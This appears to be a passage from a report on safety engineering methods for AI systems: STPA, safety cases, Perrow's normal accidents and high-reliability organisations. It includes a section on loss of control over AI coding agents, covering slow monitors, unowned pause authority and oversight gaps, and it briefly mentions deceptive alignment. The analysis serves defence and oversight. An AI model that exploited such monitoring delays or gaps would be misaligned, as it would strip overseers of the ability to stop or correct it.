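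*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article on the website of the computing association USENIX, describes a later case. A program at Google monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. Lowering a quota below what the service needs is an obvious unsafe control action. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into the program's calculations and much less into the usage figures it received. If a figure was too low, the program would reliably cut the quota to match.

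This happened to a critical service in 2021. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong. But nobody received a message about the pending change, so nobody stepped in, and the reduction caused a significant outage. The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, like the grid before its winter blackout.

Google's engineers report that they have since found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time. These figures are difficult to check. Once engineers have fixed a flaw, nobody can tell whether it would have caused an outage. The estimate of four preventable incidents also depends on a judgement that the right people would have read the analysis and acted on it.

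Learning the method takes considerable effort. Holthaus explains in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were not enough to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. A typical diagram for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, even when the software runs to millions of lines. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered for the first one attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. For a company without experts to help, the effort of learning the method may be a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the theory.

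The best comparison of STPA with an older method is by Jamal and colleagues (2022), who, as Leveson recounts, tested it against HAZOP on a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had examined the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The HAZOP team had not noticed that a valve needed to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same design, using only information from before the plant opened, and identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

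This is an impressive result, but the comparison used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so on that incident STPA could only match or beat HAZOP. A fairer test would also include plants where an STPA team had missed a hazard, to see whether HAZOP would have found it. Leveson, who developed STPA, agrees that the process industry needs more comparisons.

### Systems that learn

Google's quota program follows rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning system is harder to analyse because nobody wrote its rules. Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tested whether STPA still works for such systems in *From Silos to Systems*, using three case studies:

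- A linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. A doctor makes the final decision.
- A reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for good results.
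- Text-to-image models, which artists use to make storyboards for videos.

For the third case, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. They concluded that STPA's concepts and steps apply to AI, but that analysts must adapt them for systems that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. They explain how in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

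STPA defines loss broadly, so an analyst can include unfair treatment as well as injury. But people have to agree on what counts as a loss. Doctors can largely agree on which insulin doses are dangerous, while artists, the people in the pictures and the company that runs the model may disagree about which images are harmful. Analysts can record this disagreement in STPA, but they cannot use the method to settle it.

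Rismani and colleagues say the guideline helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, account for social causes of harm, trace each harm to people who could prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. They reached these conclusions by reflecting on their own three analyses. Those analyses are good evidence that people can carry out the steps on AI systems, but they do not show that doing so would reduce harm to patients or artists.

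*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) added experiments with a simulated drone trained by reinforcement learning to deliver packages in a forest. The drone's neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements, so there is no separate "avoid the tree" command for an analyst to put in a diagram. *RL-STPA* instead divides the flight into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and treats "avoid the obstacle" as if it were a command.

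They then wrote one unsafe action of each type. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, make an avoiding manoeuvre when nothing is there, react too late, or not turn sharply enough. To find out when such things happen, they tested the drone in increasingly strong wind:

| Wind speed | Success in avoiding the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
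| 18 m/s | 40% |

Most of the failures at 9 m/s were of the fourth type, with the drone reacting too weakly or too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, including wind up to 4.5 m/s.

That conclusion is too favourable. At 4.5 m/s, one flight in 20 failed. In still air, all 20 flights succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum that Senczyszyn and colleagues had set, which is a hazard in their own analysis. Also, 20 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 14%.

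It is also unclear how much STPA contributed, since any careful tester might have varied the wind. Its main contribution was to make the researchers measure the distance to the tree as well as whether the drone arrived, which is how they discovered the near misses. They then trained the drone in stronger wind and penalised it for flying too close, but have not yet published the results.

### AI agents inside an AI company

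An AI company that lets agents write its software has a much larger control structure than a drone does. It includes managers, safety staff, engineers and several automatic monitors. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an invented company of this kind in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

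Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's operations, so they used public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the laws that apply to these companies. They used these documents to write a single description of who is supposed to control what. They then checked it for incomplete control loops, unclear responsibilities and poor coordination between controllers, using System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description.

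The documents were fairly detailed about technical safeguards such as access controls, monitoring and code review. They were much less clear about who was in charge. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on who and what may have access
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

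The documents also named someone with authority to expand a model's use, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with authority to reduce it. They described safeguards that enforce rules, such as a list of permitted commands, but did not say who writes the rules or keeps them up to date.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that these findings concern public documents, not what happens inside any company. A company may well have someone who can stop a deployment without having published that person's role. The gaps still matter to a regulator, who cannot check whether a responsible person has done a job without knowing who that person is. The combined description may also hide some gaps, because it would include an owner if even one company's documents named one.

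Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to a simpler model with three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the AI coding agent. One unsafe control action was that the safety staff order an agent to stop too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen without anything breaking, either because a warning waits in a queue or because the staff recognise the danger at once but have to go through a slow approval procedure before they can act.

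These delays are realistic. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI account of a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to review coding agents' work. The grid operator's agent makes a change every 12 minutes during the working day, so with a monitor that slow, it could install two more changes before the engineer heard about the first. To prevent this, the operator would have to speed up the monitor, slow down the agent or make the agent wait for the result, since making the monitor more accurate would not help.

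The study also used a third method to examine how everyday variation in people's work can wear down safeguards. All of the study's results are possibilities that follow from the model the researchers drew, and the researchers had no operating data to show how often any of these possibilities occurs.

### From hazards to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A list of hazards and scenarios, however long, does not establish this. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them.

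Hazard analysis supplies much of the content of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a sequence in which engineers define the system's surroundings and purpose, identify the hazards, and write safety requirements to address them. The engineers then check that the requirements cover all the hazards and that the finished system meets the requirements. The safety case presents this work to whoever decides whether the system may operate.

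For the grid, the top claim might be that the agent's changes will not cause a long blackout. A supporting claim would be that the engineer can undo a change even when power flows are unstable. The evidence could be 200 rollbacks on a simulated unstable grid and an argument that the simulation resembles the real grid. Without STPA, the operator might have offered a year of successful monthly tests as evidence, and a reader could easily have accepted it.

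General-purpose AI makes almost every stage of the analysis harder. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a company training a large model does not know every system that others will build with it, so it cannot describe the surroundings or list the hazards. Nobody understands the trained model well enough to show that it will meet a requirement in every situation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that each application's builders should do the hazard analysis, while the model's developer works out which general claims would be most useful to them. This seems reasonable for a grid or a hospital, but it is less helpful for dangers that come from the model itself, whoever uses it.

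Several AI companies have nonetheless adopted safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) work at the University of York, a long-established centre for this kind of research, and think the AI field has adopted the term without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object mainly that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its design, not just by testing it.

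They also criticize how some of the arguments work. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument explaining why those results support it. The danger is what engineers call "paper safety", which means writing the document to confirm a decision already made.

The objection about timing is strong. As the study of coding agents shows, a model can do harm inside a company before the public uses it, and a safety case for public release would come too late to prevent that harm. Decisions during training also affect which safeguards are possible later. For example, a developer might choose a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. A safety case that began with the finished model would treat that design as a given, even though the developer could have chosen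 a different one.

However, the gap is smaller than the criticism sometimes suggests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI work discusses earlier stages, and that one of its most influential frameworks could, according to its writers, also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. Their own alternative is still a sketch. It covers two dangers, deceptive alignment and help with making weapons of mass destruction, and divides the safeguards against each into those used during development, during deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so the sketch shows how to organise an argument but does not establish that any real system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases in older industries rely on agreed standards, which advanced AI mostly lacks.

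### Judgement, ranking and completeness

Any mistakes in a hazard analysis carry over into the safety case built on it, and two competent teams can produce quite different analyses. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same documents would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. On the grid, one analyst might draw the agent as a controller and another as a tool that the engineer controls. The second analyst would never examine the agent's own commands. STPA at least shows these choices in a diagram, so colleagues can object to them.

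STPA also does not rank the scenarios it finds, so the grid operator could finish with 300 of them and no indication of which to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because they had no frequency data and thought that estimates would look more reliable than they were. Leaving scenarios unranked is better than inventing numbers, but someone still has to decide what to spend money on. One option is to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate the probability of the few that matter most. For instance, the operator could look up how often power flows become unstable to judge how urgent the waiting rule is.

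Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete, so Google's conference slides go too far in describing the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". The four types cover the ways a single command can be unsafe, but the analysts consider only the commands in their diagram, the hazards on their list and the situations they can imagine. If they had left H1 off the grid's list, the first row of the rollback table would probably have been missing too. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that completeness can't be proven for safety analysis in general, since a missing hazard may come to light only through an accident years later.

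Siddique is mainly concerned with engineers who ask a language model to write the first draft of an STPA. The time savings are attractive because an STPA of a large system can require hundreds of table entries. The drafts are useful but uneven. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

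A better draft might not solve the problem, because it may influence reviewers. Siddique describes four ways this could happen. Engineers think mostly of hazards that resemble the ones already in the draft. They spend their time checking what the model wrote instead of looking for what it left out. If they do notice a hazard that the model missed, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

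In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. If each of the four left an engineer with 80% of their ability to find missing hazards (an invented figure), together they would leave 41%. The argument is mostly theoretical, and Siddique's statement that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking is an estimate. But Siddique cites some evidence from other work. In an experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

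Carlucci and colleagues themselves used one language model to suggest loss scenarios for their STPA and another to sort them into groups. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

The order of work may matter more than the choice of model. Siddique recommends that engineers either write their own analysis before asking a model what they have missed, or work separately from the model and compare results at the end. On the grid, the engineer could fill in the rollback table alone before asking the model for further rows. This would take longer than correcting a model's draft, and nobody has yet tested whether it finds more hazards.

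## Tight coupling and normal accidents

Engineers who use STPA hope to find hazards before they cause an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems nobody could find them all, so a serious accident would eventually happen. He called this a normal accident, or system accident. It is "normal" in the sense that it follows from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare.

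*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all go wrong, so designers add alarms, spare capacity and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the failures also spread quickly, they can bring down the whole system.

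### Complexity and coupling

Perrow compared systems on two scales. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant is complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. Other signs of complexity are shared components, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and instruments that show the system's state only indirectly.

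The second scale runs from loose to tight coupling, and measures how little slack a system has. A university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher, let students take courses in a different order, or reverse a bad decision. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and operators have few substitutes for anything that goes missing.

Together the scales give a chart with four corners, in which Perrow placed these systems among others:

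| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, military expeditions |

A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but engineers can usually understand what happened, because a component simply gave way. Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where complexity produces surprises and tight coupling leaves no time to make sense of them. If such a system could also kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted society to abandon it, scale it back or redesign it.

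### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and this made matters worse. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead the operators this way.

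More than half of the reactor's core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed. Investigators blamed the operators, but Perrow thought this was unfair because they had done what they were trained to do.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because each one makes the system more complex. The fourth failure at Three Mile Island, for example, was in a newly installed safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rejects much of the rest of the theory but gives another clear example. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant,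 and part of the core melted.

### Central or local control

Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should make decisions. Tight coupling favours central control, because trouble spreads so fast that the response must be immediate and coordinated, and only people at the top can see the whole system. But in a complex system, the first sign of trouble may be a small oddity that only the people closest to it can understand. They need the freedom to act on what they see, which favours local control.

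A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central and decentralised control at the same time, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both. Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations, such as aircraft carriers, think some of them provide both. Perrow found that the managers of risky systems usually centralised control too much.

The grid operator would face the same choice. A technician at one substation might notice that a new program behaves strangely in freezing weather, but only the control room can stop the program everywhere at once. The operator could let technicians block changes at their own substations, but the substations might then run incompatible versions of the software, which was one of the three hazards in the STPA.

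### Two seconds against fifteen minutes

Suppose the grid-maintenance agent installs a faulty change that reaches all 400 substations in 2 seconds. An alarm sounds, and the engineer works out what is wrong and responds 15 minutes after the release began. That is 450 times as long as the change took to spread, so even an engineer who was twice as fast would be too late to protect a single substation. To limit the damage to four substations, someone would have to stop the release within 0.02 seconds.

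The operator could instead release each change in hourly batches of four substations, or 1% of the total. The engineer would then respond 45 minutes before the second batch was due, and the damage would stop at four substations. This would loosen the coupling without removing the fault in the change or improving the agent or the engineer.

However, slow release delays even urgent security repairs, because each change now takes about 100 hours to reach the whole grid. It also makes the grid more complex. At 10,000 changes a year, on average about 114 would be partly installed at any moment, and substations would be running many different combinations of old and new software. The operator could reduce this complexity by slowing down only the changes that affect power flows or can disconnect customers. If there were 500 of these a year, on average about six would be partly installed at a time.

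The method also depends on faults appearing quickly. A fault that took a day to appear would reach about 100 substations. The two programs that caused the winter blackout ran for months before anything happened, so a slow release would not have prevented it.

### Speed and opacity in AI systems

Anyone who has used software expects AI systems to have bugs. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) cites an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Perrow's theory is useful here only if it adds something to the expectation that AI systems will have bugs.

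Maas argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. One reason is that neural networks are opaque. When one goes wrong, its operators may be unable to tell whether the cause is a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attack. They may also fail to recognise and learn from a near miss, because nobody knows what one would look like. Another reason is that an AI system can act on an error before a person notices it.

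The people in charge also have goals besides safety. A developer with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep the details of an incident from its competitors. Races between companies or armed forces increase the pressure to deploy systems early and let them act fast. Maas describes an extreme case, a "flash war", in which opposing military systems react to each other and escalate by accident, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

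Deadlines and races would cause more accidents in simple systems too, so that part of the argument barely depends on Perrow's theory. The part about speed adds something to the expectation that systems will have bugs. Maas points out that courts act slowly on the output of a biased sentencing algorithm, which gives officials some chance to notice a pattern of errors. The same number of errors in automated trading could do damage in seconds. If this is right, people can make some AI systems safer by slowing them down, even if they don't find the bugs.

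Maas also expects some safeguards to backfire. A program that monitors an AI system is one more part that can fail unnoticed, and operators who trust it may take greater risks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the Patriot air-defence system approved its mistaken requests to fire, and it shot down friendly aircraft. Maas gives examples rather than accident rates, so we cannot tell how often safeguards do more harm than good.

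Based on this diagnosis, Maas proposes making systems slower or easier to understand, encouraging companies to share incident reports, and using a variety of AI designs so that they do not all fail together. Maas calls these ideas largely speculative. Maas does not propose simply keeping a person in the loop, because that person may have no real power to prevent an accident and may serve mainly to take the blame.

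### Connecting one model to another

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, put the AI of the time in the complex but loosely coupled part of Perrow's chart, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future AI to move into the dangerous part, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. AI has since moved some way in that direction. For example, models in the multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues studied routinely act on one another's output.

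They predict that connecting models will cause accidents even if no individual model gets worse. They give machine translation as an example of how checks can disappear. Older systems translated in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each step before it went to the next. A single neural network now does the whole job, so developers have no intermediate results to check for mistakes.

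The incidents they describe are weaker support. In one, a translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", and police arrested an innocent man. The error was serious, but it was a single wrong output that people believed, and anyone who expected bugs could have predicted something like it.

Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's scales. AI is widely available, whereas few people can build a reactor, and it is incomplete because developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both properties should make accidents more common, but only because they mean more copies and more errors, which would have that effect even if the errors never interacted.

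They suggest that a self-driving car controlled through a language model should have a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling between the car and the model. This could work for choosing a destination, but nobody would want to confirm an emergency stop. The grid's engineer already confirms each change, with at most twelve minutes for each, and still approves some harmful ones.

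### Rating a system before it fails

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's chart into a rating system. An analyst first asks whether people could step in before an error does harm:

- How long does the AI's output take to have an effect?
- How easily can people see what the system is doing, from 0 to 5?
- How often does someone look?
- How easily can they correct a problem, from 0 to 5?

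The analyst then lists the things the AI can affect, called targets, and rates each one. Coupling and complexity together determine the rated risk of a system accident. For example, loose coupling with linear interactions counts as low risk, and tight coupling with complex interactions as catastrophic. A separate rating of likely harm combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well. The analyst also estimates the worst damage a malicious person could do by taking control of the target.

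Williams and Yampolskiy rated a robot vacuum cleaner, a fictional computer and a real chatbot. These are four of their ratings:

| System and target | Coupling | Complexity | Risk of system accident | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba, its movement around a home | Medium | Moderate | Medium | Low |
| HAL 9000, life support on its spaceship | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| HAL 9000, navigation | Low | Moderate | Low | Medium |
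| Tay, posts on Twitter | High | High | Catastrophic | Low |

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016 and took it offline after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Based on Tay's coupling rating, Williams and Yampolskiy focus on the few seconds between writing a post and publishing it, and recommend that a person check every post first. A programmer looking for bugs would have tried to correct what Tay had learned. Checking every post is useful because it would also apply to faults that nobody had yet discovered.

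The ratings are less convincing as predictions, because Williams and Yampolskiy already knew how Tay had failed and that HAL kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They put the Roomba's maximum damage at a few hundred dollars, but had to add a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to free her. HAL's life support also gets a strangely low harm rating because it uses little energy, although its failure could kill everyone on board.

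One of their rules conflicts with their account of Perrow. They recommend more central control for any target with at least a medium risk of a system accident, to make it more linear and more loosely coupled. But earlier in the paper, they write that central control reduces complexity and increases coupling. Following the rule could therefore make a system easier to understand but also cause failures to spread through it faster.

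The ratings would at least reflect the benefit of releasing the agent's changes to the grid slowly. With tight coupling and complex interactions, the changes would carry a catastrophic risk. A slow release would loosen the coupling and lower the rating to medium, although the substations would still be running a confusing mixture of software.

### Hazards that people already knew about

Perrow's critics say that many supposedly normal accidents had ordinary causes, such as managers who ignored warnings. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title means a system can be unsafe however well it scores. In the disasters they examined, people had known about the hazards and not acted, and they reject the idea that disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions.

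At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from such cases:

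| Problem | Earlier disaster | What it looks like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | *Challenger* space shuttle | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot block a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Test versions that become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
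| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Passing responsibility down | Uber's crash in Tempe | Blaming the human in the loop |

These lessons suggest that investigators of a serious AI accident would find that someone in the organisation had already recognised the hazard. Expecting bugs would not by itself lead to this prediction. Such a finding would be a reason to protect employees who raise concerns and let safety reviewers stop a release, in addition to testing the model.

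But a warning found after an accident is weaker evidence than it seems, because large organisations produce many warnings and most are not followed by a disaster. Perrow makes a similar point about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find at a plant and rarely visit plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Kroll and colleagues also chose disasters as their cases, so they cannot show how often organisations with these problems avoid one. Their lessons are also hard to separate, since they use Chernobyl as an example of three of them.

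Perrow accepts much of the objection. He writes that *Challenger*, Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues are therefore wrong to present Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had described.

Even Three Mile Island is not a pure case of a normal accident. Perrow says people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that one would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be true, but an accident at a carelessly run plant cannot show what would have happened at a carefully run one. He also argues that production pressure causes more small failures, which then have more chances to combine. On this view, bad management and complexity make each other worse, so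 an investigator need not choose between them as explanations.

Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss interactions either. They describe a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. This resembles the grid agent's faulty change. If the update had gone to a small share of the machines first, it would probably have done far less damage, even if no one had been warned.

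### Whether anyone can measure or refute the theory

Perrow's scales have no units, and he gives no rule for weighing one sign of complexity against another. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that their complexity rating is subjective, because a process that baffles a beginner may seem linear to an experienced operator. Experts also disagree about particular systems. Perrow classes air transport, including traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled, though he adds that rules on the distance between aircraft have loosened the coupling somewhat. Dulac and colleagues consider air traffic control fairly simple and loosely coupled, because it divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft well apart.

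Coupling is easier to measure for one kind of event. The grid operator can time how long a change takes to reach every substation and how long the engineer takes to respond. Complexity is harder to measure because, although the operator could count how many programs use the same data, the most dangerous connections may be ones that nobody knows about.

The theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems is difficult to refute. If a plant has run safely for 40 years, supporters can say that its accident has not happened yet. If bad management causes an accident, they can call it a different kind of accident. If a whole industry stays safe, they can decide that it was never complex or tightly coupled.

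Catastrophes are rare even when accidents are not, which makes the theory still harder to test. Perrow reports that the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal. None was that bad, because the wind or the time of day happened to be favourable, or few people happened to be nearby.

Williams and Yampolskiy report a good objection, that calling accidents inevitable has little practical meaning without a time scale. A system that averages one accident every 10,000 years will almost certainly have one eventually, but the chance of one during a 30-year working life is about 0.3%, which many people would accept.

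Testing a comparison would be better. If two companies release equally faulty software, the one that sends each update to all its customers at once should have larger failures. Researchers could check this against outage records, and could also check whether adding safeguards reduced the number of accidents. Maas, Bianchi and colleagues, and Williams and Yampolskiy did not make such comparisons, so their case for applying the theory to AI rests mostly on resemblance.

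### Whether complex systems can be made safe

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was right about what makes systems dangerous but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. They say he considered only one remedy, redundancy (backups and duplicate safeguards), which does add complexity. Engineers have better remedies that often make a system simpler, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, separating parts that do not need to affect each other, or shaping connectors so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way.

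This is a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies will make these changes. Perrow notes that Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but much less efficient. Dulac and colleagues agree that safety often requires giving up some performance, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much. An AI company that expects its competitors to move faster may be unwilling to give up any performance.

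Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in thinking that added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. This condition is hard to meet for AI. The grid operator can draw the links between the agent, the checker and the substations, but nobody can draw a comparable diagram of what goes on inside the agent's neural network.

The operator can still simplify the agent's surroundings by separating the regions of the grid, so that no single change can reach all of them, and by removing permissions the agent does not need. Some protections do not depend on knowing what will go wrong. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, a hospital with its own generator can keep patients alive through a blackout that no analyst foresaw.

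## Reliable organisations and the gradual weakening of safeguards

Perrow doubted that any organisation could run a complex, tightly coupled system indefinitely without a serious accident. Partly in response, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to see how some organisations seemed to manage it. They used the term high-reliability organisation for one that runs dangerous technology with very few accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings as five habits.

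The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich brought this research to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which describes the five habits. The right-hand column below applies them to the grid-maintenance agent.

| Habit | What people in the organisation do | What the grid operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every mistake and near miss, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Investigate if the checker stops finding faults |
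| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training, who challenge one another's explanations | Ask a programmer and a power engineer to explain the same fault separately |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing and why | Have someone watch the whole grid as changes go live |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising together when something surprising happens | Rehearse a blackout that rollback cannot fix |
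| Under-specified structures | Leave decisions to whoever has the expertise, and let anyone halt operations | Let a substation technician stop a release |

The habit of under-specifying structures is a response to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. It lets people close to the work act on what they see, while managers stay available at all times.

Preoccupation with failure goes against most people's instincts. On the earlier figures, the grid's checker should stop about nine harmful changes a year. If nothing has changed, the chance that it stops none for six months is only about 1%. An operator who sees this might be pleased, but needs to find out whether the agent has become much better or the checker has stopped working.

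Critics object that these organisations had advantages many others lack. Their technology was stable, so a carrier's crew could practise the same launch thousands of times. They could also put safety ahead of output, for instance by cancelling a day's flying in peacetime. Because the researchers chose organisations with good records, it is also hard to tell how much the organisations' habits contributed to those records.

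AI companies have much less stability. Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) lists very frequent changes in technology, poorly developed institutions and competition between countries among the obstacles to making general-purpose AI safe. A team that has spent months learning how one model misbehaves may have to start again with the next. Companies do sometimes put safety first. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that Anthropic delayed a model to make it safer and more secure. But a high-reliability organisation routinely puts safety first, which is hard for a company that loses customers when it delays a release.

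### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry found a partial solution after Three Mile Island. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, so one company's accident hurt the whole industry. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants.

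The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, and credits the institute with making nuclear plants safer and more profitable. The writer sits on the institute's advisory board and so is not neutral. Still, peer review could make it easier for companies to be cautious, because none would have to be cautious alone.

It would be harder to run in AI. Companies may refuse to lend their best engineers or show competitors their secrets. Live Science also points out that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Companies usually regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in, and the Los Angeles Times article doubts that the US government can still make that threat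 credibly.

### Dietterich's advice and the problem of near misses

Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organisation. The AI would look for anomalies in its own behaviour and surroundings, and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. Dietterich also recommended combining diverse models so that no single model's error decides the outcome, although later experiments found that different models often make the same mistakes.

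A more practical recommendation was not to deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted on arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about ten in eleven alarms were wrong. Officers at a public event may have time to check each alarm and correct the errors. An officer with a body camera who is facing someone possibly armed does not, even if the software is equally accurate, and a false alarm could get that person killed.

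Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and to halt operations when they detect them. This suggestion is riskier, because software that can halt the work of the grid's control room could do so by mistake. The paper is a short note, and Dietterich did not test any of these ideas in it.

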